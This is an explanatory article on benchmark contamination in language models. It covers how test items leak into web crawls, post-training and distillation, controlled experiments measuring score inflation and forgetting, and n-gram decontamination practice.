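# Benchmark contamination: how leaked answers inflate AI test scores, and what held-out tests and recency windows can do about it

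## What contamination is and how answers reach a model

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems and a rule for marking the answers. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run each new model on many benchmarks and publish the share of problems it gets right. MMLU, one of the best known, contains thousands of multiple-choice questions from academic and professional subjects. SWE-bench contains faults from real software projects, which the model has to repair. Companies use the scores to rank and choose models. The problems are only a sample, and the scores matter because readers expect a model to do about as well on similar problems it has not seen before.

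Contamination undermines that expectation. It is the exposure of a model to test items, their answers or close equivalents, either in training or during the test itself. Score inflation is the part of a score due to contamination. The two need separate names because a model can be exposed to a test item without its score rising. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) compares two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other by having the answer key beforehand. The examiner cannot tell them apart by their marks.

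### Training and testing

Machine learning has an old safeguard against this. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes the whole field as depending on one trick, splitting the data into a part for training and a part for testing. The University of Cambridge's teaching page *Dataset splitting* explains that the split is needed because a lookup table would be enough if a system only ever faced cases from its training data. The researcher trains on one part and keeps the other as a held-out test set. When both parts are random draws from the same collection, accuracy on the held-out part is a fair estimate of accuracy on further draws.

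No single researcher makes that split for language models, because developers train them on a large slice of the public web, while other people write the benchmarks and often post them there. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean the text. In pretraining, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. It predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, and when it makes mistakes, the training procedure adjusts its weights, the strengths of its internal connections. This procedure does not distinguish test questions from other text.

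In the next stage, post-training, developers fine-tune the model on selected examples, such as questions paired with good answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers and assign rewards automatically, so developers want large sets of problems with checkable answers, such as those in benchmarks.

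Testing comes last, and on a multiple-choice benchmark the tester compares the model's choice with the answer key. On SWE-bench, the model receives a bug report and the code as it was before the fix, and it writes a change to the code. The tester then runs a set of tests that the model has not seen, some to check the fix and some to check that nothing else broke. The model succeeds only if every test passes. In many newer benchmarks, the model works as an agent with access to files, a command line or a web browser.

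Outsiders can rarely check whether a model was exposed to a benchmark, since they do not have the training data. Most developers either do not track contamination or do not disclose it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### The routes

The simplest way for answers to reach a model is through a web page that contains a copy of the benchmark. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search index over 46 terabytes of internet text, including crawls from January to March 2025, and searched it for test items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted how many of the strings occurred in the text. Twelve benchmarks showed more than trivial overlap. SQuAD, a reading test, had the most, at up to 40% of its items. Across the benchmarks, most of the matched questions appeared alongside the correct answer. These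 figures measure potential exposure, because developers filter crawled text before training, and a model whose developer filtered carefully may have been trained on fewer of the items.

How much of a benchmark leaks depends heavily on where its items came from. Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, searched for six multiple-choice benchmarks in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text for pretraining. They found 45.8% of the items in C-Eval, a Chinese collection of exam questions, and 29.1% of those in MMLU, but only 1.1% of those in Winogrande, which were written from scratch. They attribute the difference to people sharing and discussing exam questions online. Pages that included the answer were far more common than pages that showed only the question, and 40.6% of C-Eval's items appeared with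 their answers. The search ended in October 2023, so the percentages are dated, but exam questions plausibly still leak more than items written from scratch in newer benchmarks.

As with the exam sites, answers can also reach a model through the source material for a benchmark's items, even if the benchmark file itself never leaks. SWE-bench takes its problems from public code repositories, which contain the original bug reports and the human programmers' fixes, and many developers train models on those repositories. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI probed three models from three companies on a vetted set of 500 of these problems and found that each could reproduce the reference fix, or specific wording from the problem statement, for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. That benchmark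 also draws on the histories of code repositories, some public and some private. OpenAI later reported that leading models' pass rate on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The rise alone does not show how much of the gain came from skill.

Keeping the questions secret does not prevent this kind of contamination. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private clinical genetics benchmark built from published case reports. Nobody outside has seen the questions, but the diagnoses are in the medical literature and so in the training data. The problem is hard to avoid in law, medicine and computer security, where the correct answer usually has to be public before anyone can write a question about it.

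Answers also reach models in altered form. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups keep a problem's structure while changing its wording. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds derivative datasets, which repackage older ones, and distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher was trained on test items, its outputs can carry them into the student's training data even if nobody copied a benchmark file. Developers now use a lot of such synthetic text. Much of it can escape a word-for-word search, because a semantic duplicate (a text equivalent to a test item in different words, code or language) doesn't have to share any long phrase with the original.

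Test answers can also reach a model during post-training, which gets less scrutiny than the web crawl. Li and colleagues noted, for instance, that OpenAI's contamination study for GPT-4 covered only the pretraining data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in the reinforcement-learning set. The Olmo team reported results on ZebraLogic. The team has since fixed the error, which looks like an honest one, but outsiders could catch it only because the data was open. Some developers may also add test items on purpose to rank higher on a leaderboard.

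The last way answers can reach a model is after training, when an agent with a browser or a file system can find them during the test. This kind of contamination is a property of the particular run rather than of the benchmark or the training data.

### Reciting, recalling, practising and knowing

Discussions of contamination tend to run together several things that a model might be doing when it gives a right answer.

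A model recites an item when it reproduces the item's wording. In OpenAI's probe, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, reproduced details of a SWE-bench task's description and reference repair verbatim when given only the task's identification number. Recitation is strong evidence that a model has seen an item but weak evidence that this raised its score, because the model may recite a question whose answer it never saw or one it could have solved anyway.

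Recalling an answer means giving it from memory instead of working it out, and a model can do this without being able to recite the question. One SWE-bench task had hidden checks that required a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a statement that Django, the software involved, had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The model still had to write working code, so its answer drew on both recall and skill. This is common and makes the two hard to separate afterwards.

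Practice is training on other problems of the same type. Some researchers count it as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses the term "domain-level" contamination for training data from the same distribution as the test, such as the other half of the same benchmark. That definition is broad, since almost any training on school mathematics resembles some mathematics test. Here, practice counts as contamination only when the material contains test items or close equivalents. The broader definition still reflects a fair concern, because a model may learn the template of a word problem and then make mistakes when someone changes the names and numbers or inserts an irrelevant clause.

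Most benchmarks are meant to measure how well a model knows a subject. A model that learned pharmacology from textbooks and then answers a new question about drug interactions has not cheated.

Whether a score misleads depends on the claim it is used to support. Angulo and colleagues count prior access as contamination when it lets the system reach the score by some route other than the claimed capability. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) describes a test that asked for the day of the week of a date in a table of exercise sessions. The table was absent from the training data, but 844 records in unrelated tables contained the relevant pairing of dates and weekdays. The score therefore supports the claim that the model can name the weekday for dates of that sort, but it is very weak evidence that the model can do calendar arithmetic.

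Whether prior exposure undermines a score depends on what the score is meant to show. The usual claim is that a model can solve unfamiliar problems of a certain type. Recalled answers undermine that claim, but practice on similar problems does not. Practice on logic puzzles does undermine the broader claim that a high score on them shows general reasoning ability. Subject knowledge is a problem only for claims that exclude it. For example, if a model's training data includes the discovery that a gene causes a disease, naming that gene is not evidence that the model can predict such discoveries. A claim that one model is better than another is weaker whenever their exposure differs, even if each score is only slightly off.

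### How much a leak can add

Simple arithmetic connects the size of a leak to the size of the inflation. Let c be the share of a benchmark's items that leaked, a the accuracy the model would have without exposure, and m its accuracy on the leaked items. The score S is a weighted average:

S = (1 − c)a + cm

If c = 10%, a = 60% and m = 95%, the clean nine-tenths of the benchmark contribute 54 points and the leaked tenth contributes 9.5, so the model scores 63.5%. The score inflation, S − a = c(m − a), is 3.5 points, which would put the model ahead of an unexposed rival with an accuracy of 62%. For a model that would have reached 90% unaided, the same c and m add only half a point, because it would have answered most of the leaked questions correctly anyway.

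Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, estimate this quantity from finished models. Their "estimated performance gain" is the score on all items minus the score on the clean subset, the items with no detected overlap with the training data. It equals the true inflation only if the leaked items were originally as difficult as the rest. The value of c also depends on what counts as contamination. Singh and colleagues ask whether part of an item is enough, and whether a single occurrence among 1.4 trillion tokens gives a model any advantage.

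For leaked items, m need not be close to 100%. The model would have got some of them right anyway, and it may still miss others. Suppose exposure never makes a right answer wrong, and makes a wrong answer right with probability r. Then m = a + r(1 − a), and the m of 95% in the example implies that r is 87.5%. If r were only 12.5%, m would be 65% and the score 60.5%, so the same leak would inflate the score by half a point. Such weak effects do occur. Li and colleagues found well over a quarter of MMLU on the web, but the models they tested did not do consistently better on the matched questions. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that a right answer alone doesn't show whether exposure produced it, so measuring the size of the effect takes controlled experiments.

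The formula also leaves out the effect that training on leaked items can have on the clean ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the half they had held back. Suppose that, in the worked example, training on the leaked tenth also raises a, the accuracy on the other items, from 60% to 65%. The score becomes 68%, which is 8 points of inflation, but comparing it with the score on the clean items would show only 3.

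## How much exposure raises a score

How much a leak inflates a score depends on r, the chance that exposure turns a wrong answer into a right one. Nobody can measure r directly on a finished commercial model, because there is no copy trained without the leaked items to compare it with. Some researchers have therefore trained their own models, deliberately adding known amounts of test items to the training data.

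### Planting questions in pretraining

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained models with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages. They pooled questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, and set 10,000 aside. They divided the rest into groups and inserted each question at random places in the training text, 4 times for one group, 12 for another and 144 for the most exposed. Each inserted question came with its correct answer, worded exactly as in the later test.

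The 10,000 unseen questions show how well a model does without exposure, provided that seeing one question doesn't help with another. All of the benchmarks contained near-duplicates, such as two questions about closing a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door", so Bordt and colleagues filtered these out. On the unseen questions, a heavily exposed model then scored 42.2% and a clean one scored 41.9%. The leak had no measurable effect on other questions, unlike in the MuSR experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on a single benchmark.

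The effect of a few copies also depends on how much other text the model trains on. Bordt and colleagues express this as a multiple of a standard ratio, which takes its name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The research behind Chinchilla concluded that developers who double the size of a model should also double its training text, and its figures work out at about 20 tokens per parameter. A run with 20 tokens per parameter is "one Chinchilla" long, and a run with 100 is five. At one Chinchilla, the models had these accuracies:

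| Parameters | Training tokens | Unseen questions | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 2.5 billion | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 7 billion | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 15.5 billion | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Four exposures turned about a third of the largest model's wrong answers into right ones (r = 32%), and 144 exposures turned about nine in ten. For the smallest model, four exposures gave an r of only 10%. The largest model gained more even though it was trained on 13 times as much text, which made the four copies a 13 times smaller share of its training data. The difference was even wider when Bordt and colleagues trained both models on 7 billion tokens. Four copies then added 5 points to the small model's score and 20 to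 the large model's.

The effect of a single copy is harder to measure. Bordt and colleagues estimate that it could add as much as 3 points to the 774-million-parameter model's score, although one copy of 10,000 questions would make up only 0.003% of its training tokens. They left single copies out of the main experiment because the differences, often a point or two, were about as large as the margin of error.

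Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested the effect of single copies. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and paired each with a model trained on the same text without the inserted benchmark questions. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on three benchmarks. That result is uncertain, because *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) reanalysed the Hubble models and found that chance differences in difficulty between the groups of questions could be about as large as the effect of four copies. The effects of larger numbers of copies were clearly greater than those chance differences.

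### Forgetting

Most recent models train for much longer than one Chinchilla, and the effect of a leak can disappear in runs that long. Twelve copies added 18 points to the 124-million-parameter model's score in a run of two Chinchillas but had no measurable effect in a run of fifteen.

To find out why, Bordt and colleagues inserted all the test questions between the first and second Chinchilla, then continued training on fresh, clean text. After one more Chinchilla, every group of exposed questions still had an advantage. After five more, none did, including the questions the model had seen 144 times. When they instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the advantage shrank but levelled off above zero.

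Bordt and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter forerunner of Olmo 3. Starting from a partly trained version, they added four benchmarks to the training data, with each question appearing four times, and average accuracy rose by 17 points. After ordinary training for 13% of the remaining steps, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The model returned to its clean accuracy on two of the benchmarks and stayed about 2 points above it on the other two. A version with 1 billion parameters forgot much faster. The larger model had 5.9 times as many parameters, and when they gave it 5.9 times as many tokens, the two forgetting curves nearly coincided. If that pattern holds for bigger models, the amount of fresh text needed to forget a leak grows in proportion to model size.

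Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step. Let γᵢ be the learning rate (the size of the adjustments) at step i, and λ the strength of the decay. By step t, the adjustment from an earlier step s has shrunk by the factor

w = (1 − γₛ₊₁λ)(1 − γₛ₊₂λ) … (1 − γₜλ)

In the small model, the advantage on leaked questions faded faster than this factor, w, so Bordt and colleagues use w as a cautious guide to forgetting in runs too large for them to repeat. By the end of training, w is close to zero for the first 40% of OLMo-7B's run and the first 10% of the run for Meta's Llama 3 405B. They conclude that these models have probably forgotten their earliest data. For Llama, the calculation does not support that conclusion for the other 90% of the run, and it relies on an assumed value for λ.

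Two later studies found the same kind of forgetting. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with a model from the OLMo 2 series and found strong forgetting, but the questions with 144 copies kept a statistically significant advantage after five Chinchillas. They tentatively attribute this advantage to differences between the groups of questions. Wei and colleagues varied when the test items appeared in training. The finished model had not memorised items inserted only in the first quarter, but it memorised more when they were inserted only in the last quarter than when they were inserted throughout.

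Bordt and colleagues had found the largest effect when a question's copies were spread evenly over the training run, rather than mostly at the end. But in their comparison the copies fell early or late by chance, whereas Wei and colleagues moved them deliberately, which is a stronger test. A leak late in training probably raises scores the most.

### Copying a whole test set

On a multiple-choice test, a model only has to prefer one short answer to a few others. Many current benchmarks require a full written solution, which is much more to memorise. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied contamination of one such benchmark, MATH, whose test set contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, each on the compute-optimal amount of data for its size ("one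 Chinchilla"), and included from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set. The copies replaced other text, so the training run stayed the same length. Unlike Bordt and colleagues, they trained a separate model for each number of copies, which gives tighter control but limited them to smaller models.

With up to 10 copies of the test set in the training text, the score stayed near that of a clean model. At around 100 copies, it jumped to near the maximum. The test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies make up 2% of the training text for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. An accidental leak of one benchmark is unlikely to add nearly that much.

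The models had learned the text of the solutions and nothing more general. Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on two altered versions of the problems, one with only the wording changed and another with new numbers and answers. On either version, models trained on as many as 316 copies of the originals solved at most 0.04% of the problems, or two in 5,000.

Randomness in choosing tokens can also easily disrupt a model's recitation of a long solution. A setting called the sampling temperature controls this randomness. At temperature 0, the program always picks the token the model rates most probable, and higher temperatures make it more likely to pick less probable ones. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

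Longer solutions are harder to reproduce from memory because the risk of departing from the memorised text compounds with each token. If a model has a 99% chance of staying on the memorised text at each token, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change in temperature reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

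Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula. They find that for most models the loss at token t (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token) is roughly E + A·t^(−α), where E, A and α depend on the model and the number of copies. Adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a solution of T tokens:

P(T) ≈ exp[ −E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) ]

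If E is well above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length. If E is close to zero and α is less than 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If E is close to zero and α is greater than 1, the model's confidence in successive tokens rises fast enough to limit the total risk of error, so the chance levels off above zero even for very long solutions. Raising the temperature in effect lowers α, which can move a model from the third case to the second.

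Their most striking result concerns the loss rather than the score. They fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts how loss falls with more computation, for each number of copies R:

L(C, R) = E₀(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here L is the average loss on the reference solutions and C is the training computation, about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. C₀ and α are constants fitted for each R. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so E₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. The estimate of E₀ was 3.594 with no copies of the test set and 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model that had seen even one copy had a loss below 3.594, so by this estimate a single copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computation on clean text would.

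This conclusion assumes that a curve fitted to models of up to 344 million parameters holds at any scale. A loss of 3.594 means that the model gives each correct token an average probability (a geometric mean) of less than 3%. That seems very poor for a model with unlimited computation, so the true floor is probably lower. One copy also hardly changed the share of problems solved. The result is good evidence that a single copy affects a model's probabilities, but not that it inflates a score.

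### Teaching a private fact

All these experiments compare leaked questions with clean ones, or exposed models with clean ones, and researchers can balance the other differences between the two groups only on average. Singh's LeakScale experiment instead compares each task with itself.

Singh built 2,048 new programming tasks, half of them database queries and half short Python programs. Each task leaves one value open and offers four candidates. For example, a program might select all records with a value of at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private registry determines the correct candidate, and nothing in the task reveals it, so a model without access to the registry can only guess, with a 25% chance of being right. Singh's software marks each answer by running the program with the chosen value on hidden data and checking the output. Only the registered value gives the right output every time.

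Singh then fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B, using adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. For each model and type of task, Singh trained one adapter on the registered values for half of the tasks and a second adapter on those for the other half. Each task's answer was therefore in the training data of only one adapter, and the effect of exposure is the difference between the two adapters' accuracies. This comparison cancels out the difficulty of the tasks, since both adapters are tested on the same ones, and the general effect of fine-tuning, since both had the same amount.

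| Model and type of task | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain, original task | Gain, reworded | Gain, renamed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points | 3.3 points |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 points | 7.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 points | 10.3 points | 5.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 points | 4.1 points | 4.5 points |

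Almost all of the gains remained when Singh reworded the tasks. When Singh renamed the tables or data fields, the gains shrank by about half or more in two of the four cases, but they did not disappear.

These gains are small for models that saw each answer 64 times, 32 times in each of two formats. One reason may be that Singh ran the adapters at only 28% to 44% of full strength. The strength and the sampling temperature also varied from case to case, so the table is not a fair comparison of Mistral with Gemma. The margins of error don't include random variation between training runs, since there was only one adapter for each half. LeakScale is strong evidence that exposure causes higher scores and that the effect can persist after rewording, but weak evidence about how many points a leak from the web would add.

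### Why rewording mattered in one experiment only

Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording removed the whole benefit of a leak, while Singh found that it removed almost none. The experiments differ in several ways. In the first, small models had memorised long passages during pretraining and had to reproduce a solution from a prompt that no longer matched the start of the passage. In the second, the LeakScale models had learned to match keys with values during fine-tuning. Rewording left the key in place, and the model only had to pick its value from a list of four. Schaeffer and colleagues also changed the numbers, which is a harsher test than either kind of rewording because it makes the memorised answer wrong.

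The Hubble models help separate these explanations because they show both patterns within pretraining. In one experiment, Wei and colleagues inserted paraphrases of MMLU questions and of short invented biographies. The models could not answer the original MMLU questions, but they could answer new prompts about the people in the biographies, such as where someone had studied. Both sets of paraphrases went through the same training, so neither training stage nor model size can explain the difference. The content of the text seems to matter a great deal, since a fact about a named person is easier to carry over to a new wording than the answer to an exam question.

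Model size probably matters too. Bordt and colleagues tested only exact copies because they thought their small models were less able than large ones to use related text. Fine-tuning makes transfer from related text to the test items more likely, but the transfer may be incomplete. Spiesberger and colleagues found that fine-tuning on semantic duplicates raises benchmark scores. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026), models fine-tuned on paraphrased test items did better on the paraphrases than on the originals, so some of the benefit was tied to the wording. The comparison does not show whether scores on the originals also rose.

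### Capacity and incentive

One copy of a test item raised accuracy in some of the Hubble models, while 12 copies had no measurable effect on a small model after long training. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute such contrasts to two factors that determine how much a model memorises a test set. The first is capacity, which is the model's number of parameters. The second is incentive, which is how much memorising the test set would reduce the training loss. The incentive grows with the dose, the share of the training tokens that comes from the benchmark.

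Training reduces the average loss over all tokens. Suppose memorising a test set lowers the loss on its own tokens by 3. If those tokens are 2% of the training data, the average falls by 0.06, which is a large improvement. If they are 0.003%, the average falls by only 0.00009, and learning almost any other regularity in the text would lower it more. The test set's share of the data grows with extra copies and shrinks as clean text is added. A larger model also has more capacity to learn details that reduce the average loss only slightly.

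The reanalysis in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* fits this account well. The 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 100 billion tokens needed the fewest copies to show an effect. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens responded strongly to moderate and high doses, while the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens showed large effects only at high doses. In the one-Chinchilla runs of Bordt and colleagues, capacity outweighed dose. The dose from four copies was 13 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the gain rose from 6 points in the smallest to 16 in the largest.

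The effect of leaked items also depends on when the model sees them. The items that Wei and colleagues inserted in the first quarter of training made up the same share of the data as those they inserted in the last quarter, but the results were very different. A full account has to combine the amount of exposure with how much the model forgets afterward.

### From small models to frontier ones

These pretraining experiments stop at 8 billion parameters, and LeakScale's fine-tuning stops at 31 billion. The most capable models are generally much larger, so subtracting a figure found in these experiments is not a reliable way to correct a published score. The direction of the effects is more dependable than their size. More copies, later exposure and larger models increase the inflation, and more fresh text reduces it.

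Many recent models have trained on plenty of fresh text. OLMo-7B trained for 17.5 Chinchillas and Llama 3 70B for more than ten, well past the five after which the small model of Bordt and colleagues had forgotten all the leaked questions. The largest model in a series can get much less text for its size. On about the same 15 trillion tokens, Llama 3 405B would have trained for less than two Chinchillas. When the small model trained for two, 12 copies of each leaked question still added 18 points to its accuracy.

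The experiments also held the number of copies fixed while adding clean text, whereas a developer who enlarges a web crawl picks up more copies of popular benchmarks. At one copy per 100 billion tokens, 15 trillion tokens would contain 150 copies unless the developer removed them. The ratio of copies to clean text would then stay the same, and the larger model would have more capacity to memorise.

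Forgetting protects least against leaks in post-training, which comes last and uses far less text than pretraining. In LeakScale, the examples with registered values made up 8% to 19% of the fine-tuning data, a very high share compared with what a web crawl would contain. Bordt and colleagues tested only pretraining.

Later training can also change the effect of an earlier leak. When Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems, loss on the test set fell for models previously trained on fewer than 10 copies of it and rose for those trained on more. The heavily exposed models were losing their memorised solutions, though most improved on problems with changed numbers. A drop in a test score after fine-tuning may therefore indicate earlier contamination rather than lost skill. Reinforcement learning may work differently. In *The Impact of Post-training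 on Data Contamination* (2026), larger models trained this way after a leak improved on outside benchmarks as well as the leaked ones.

The complete collapse under rewording is the result least likely to carry over to frontier models. Schaeffer and colleagues' models could solve almost no MATH problems unaided, so nearly all their points came from reciting memorized text. A frontier model can already solve most such problems, so it may need to memorize only the final answer or the key step and can work out the rest. What it memorized could still help when the problem is reworded or the temperature is raised.

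## Removing test items from training data

A developer can search the training data for test items and delete them before training begins. This step, called decontamination, addresses the source of the problem, but usually only the developer can do it. The usual method is good at finding word-for-word copies but misses those that have been reworded, translated or rewritten as different code, and these are now the harder part of the problem.

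### The procedure

The developer first lists the benchmarks to protect and the part of each one to search for. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 evaluation datasets* is one such list, made for cleaning the post-training data of a small open model. Most entries name the column that holds the question, and some also name a subset or split. One benchmark has 57 subsets, and its entry includes a note that all of them need checking. Questions make better search terms than answers because, as Xu and colleagues point out, an answer may be a single option or a number. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues search for the passage.

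The next step is to normalise the text, usually by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that small formatting differences don't hide a copy. *TinyGSM* (2023), which trained small models on 11 million school mathematics questions written by GPT models, also removed the numbers, so that a test problem copied with new quantities would still match the original.

The developer then builds an index of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The index records which test items contain each run. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 runs, so a 40-word question contains 28 runs of 13 words. A program moves through every training document one word at a time and looks up the run that starts there. Each look-up takes about the same time whether the index covers one benchmark or two hundred, so the search remains practical over trillions of tokens.

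A single shared run of text may be a coincidence, so the developer sets a threshold. Xu and colleagues call a test item clean if less than 20% of its 50-character strings appear in the training text, dirty if at least 80% do, and suspicious in between. *Infini-gram* (2024), which built a language model from n-gram counts, instead checked each training document and dropped it if at least 80% of its 13-word runs appeared in the test data. This removed 0.08% of the documents in RedPajama, an open collection of training text, and five-sixths of those came from the code-hosting site GitHub. The rule suits test data made up of whole documents, but it would miss a question quoted on a long web page. If a 1,000-word page contains a 50-word test question, only 38 of the page's 988 13-word runs, or 4%, come from the test.

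The last decision is how much to delete around a match. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data, using a 13-word rule that later developers adopted as standard. OpenAI first dropped every document that shared a 13-word run with a test. This removed whole books, for example because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted a line from one. OpenAI then cut out only the matching run and a window of 200 characters around it, and dropped a document only if the cuts left more than ten pieces. It also ignored any run that matched more than ten training documents, since most such runs were common phrases or legal boilerplate. As a result, a test question copied into eleven different documents could pass the filter.

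The GPT-3 filter also had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books. By the time Brown and colleagues discovered this, retraining the model would have cost too much. They left out the results for four benchmarks based on Wikipedia and one based on children's books, because these were almost entirely in the training data. For the other benchmarks, they compared the full score with the score on the clean subset.

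Developers have to repeat all of this, with the same rules, whenever they add data, including post-training examples and synthetic text from other models. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes the data for a model that screens messages for attacks on chatbots. Some preparation stages dropped any row with more than 50% overlap, but the stage that supplied most of the data dropped only exact copies of whole messages at least 40 characters long. In the finished data, 21.3% of the prompts from one benchmark still overlapped, even though that benchmark was on the list to remove.

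### Short and long n-grams

If the matched runs are short, the filter also flags ordinary text. An early version of the HiveTraceGuard-Pro filter matched runs of four characters and removed 92% to 96% of the candidate rows, so the developers replaced it. Brown and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with anagram puzzles, which are so short that the filter had to match runs of two words. Most of the matches were palindromes and other trivial cases, such as "kayak = kayak", rather than leaked solutions.

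If n is large, a few edits are enough to hide a copy, because changing one word breaks every run of n words that contains it. In a 40-word question, changing the 13th, 26th and 39th words leaves no run of 13 intact, although the other 37 words are the same. An item with fewer than n words has no run to match, and the GPT-3 filter skipped most examples of fewer than eight words.

The number of matching questions depends heavily on how long a shared run of words must be to count as a match. Of the 11 million synthetic questions in TinyGSM, 22 shared a run of 13 words with the test set of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and about 38,000 shared a run of eight. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many questions were copies, because many of the 38,000 probably share only a stock phrase such as "how many does she have left", and both counts may miss reworded problems.

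Fuzzy matching avoids some of this by measuring how much two texts overlap, instead of requiring one long identical run. In the 40-word example, the three changes break only 8 of the 38 three-word runs, leaving 79% intact. A filter that flags any pair with more than, say, 60% of its three-word runs in common would find the copy. It would also need to give little weight to common phrases, or short questions on the same topic would match by accident.

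A long exact match between a test item and the training data does not prove that the answer leaked. Brown and colleagues' check flagged more than 90% of the items in three reading tests. In every match they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions or answers, and the model is given the passage during the test anyway.

No version of the method reliably catches translated test items. The final HiveTraceGuard-Pro data had a 27.1% overlap with a Russian benchmark of prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a chatbot's instructions. Its overlap with an English benchmark translated from the same items was 0.07%. Changing n would not fix this, because a sentence and its translation share hardly any words.

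### What a careful developer does now

*K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes current practice in unusual detail. The team, based at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, released six open models and most of the training data. It collected 208 benchmarks and split each item into a question, an answer and, if there was one, a passage, so that a document with only the question would score lower than one with the whole item.

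The team adapted its program from a tool by the Allen Institute for AI, which develops the Olmo models. The program searches for any run of eight tokens from a benchmark question, then extends each match token by token and scores the overlap. Rare runs add more to the score than common ones, and shorter items require a closer match. This is a compromise between the two approaches to matching, since a short exact match flags a document and a broader comparison determines whether to remove it. The team deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more.

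Matches were rare in all the data. The highest rate was 0.026% of documents, in a set of instruction-following and reasoning examples, and almost every other source with any matches had a rate of 0.01% or less. The team had removed 88,625 documents from the 30 datasets it had finished cleaning. Most matches were nearly exact copies, and about 85% were with MMLU or its harder successor, MMLU-Pro.

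Those percentages understate the exposure. The program found 117,227 matches with MMLU, whose test set has about 14,000 questions. If the matches were spread evenly, each question would have appeared about eight times. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, even four copies raised models' scores after short training runs, so removing the matches was clearly worthwhile.

The team scanned the training data for all 208 entries on its benchmark list but removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results. Those 18 account for 27 entries, so matches with the other 181 mostly stayed in the data. This doesn't affect the published scores, but anyone who later tests the models on one of the other benchmarks should check the data for matches first.

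The K2 Team acknowledges that its method will not find paraphrased or translated test items. This is a serious limitation for these models because about 10 trillion tokens of their pretraining data are synthetic, and the team says that synthetic data built from benchmark problems can cause contamination. The scan found no matches with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, which is good evidence that the training data contains no near-exact copies of those questions but little evidence that it contains no reworded ones.

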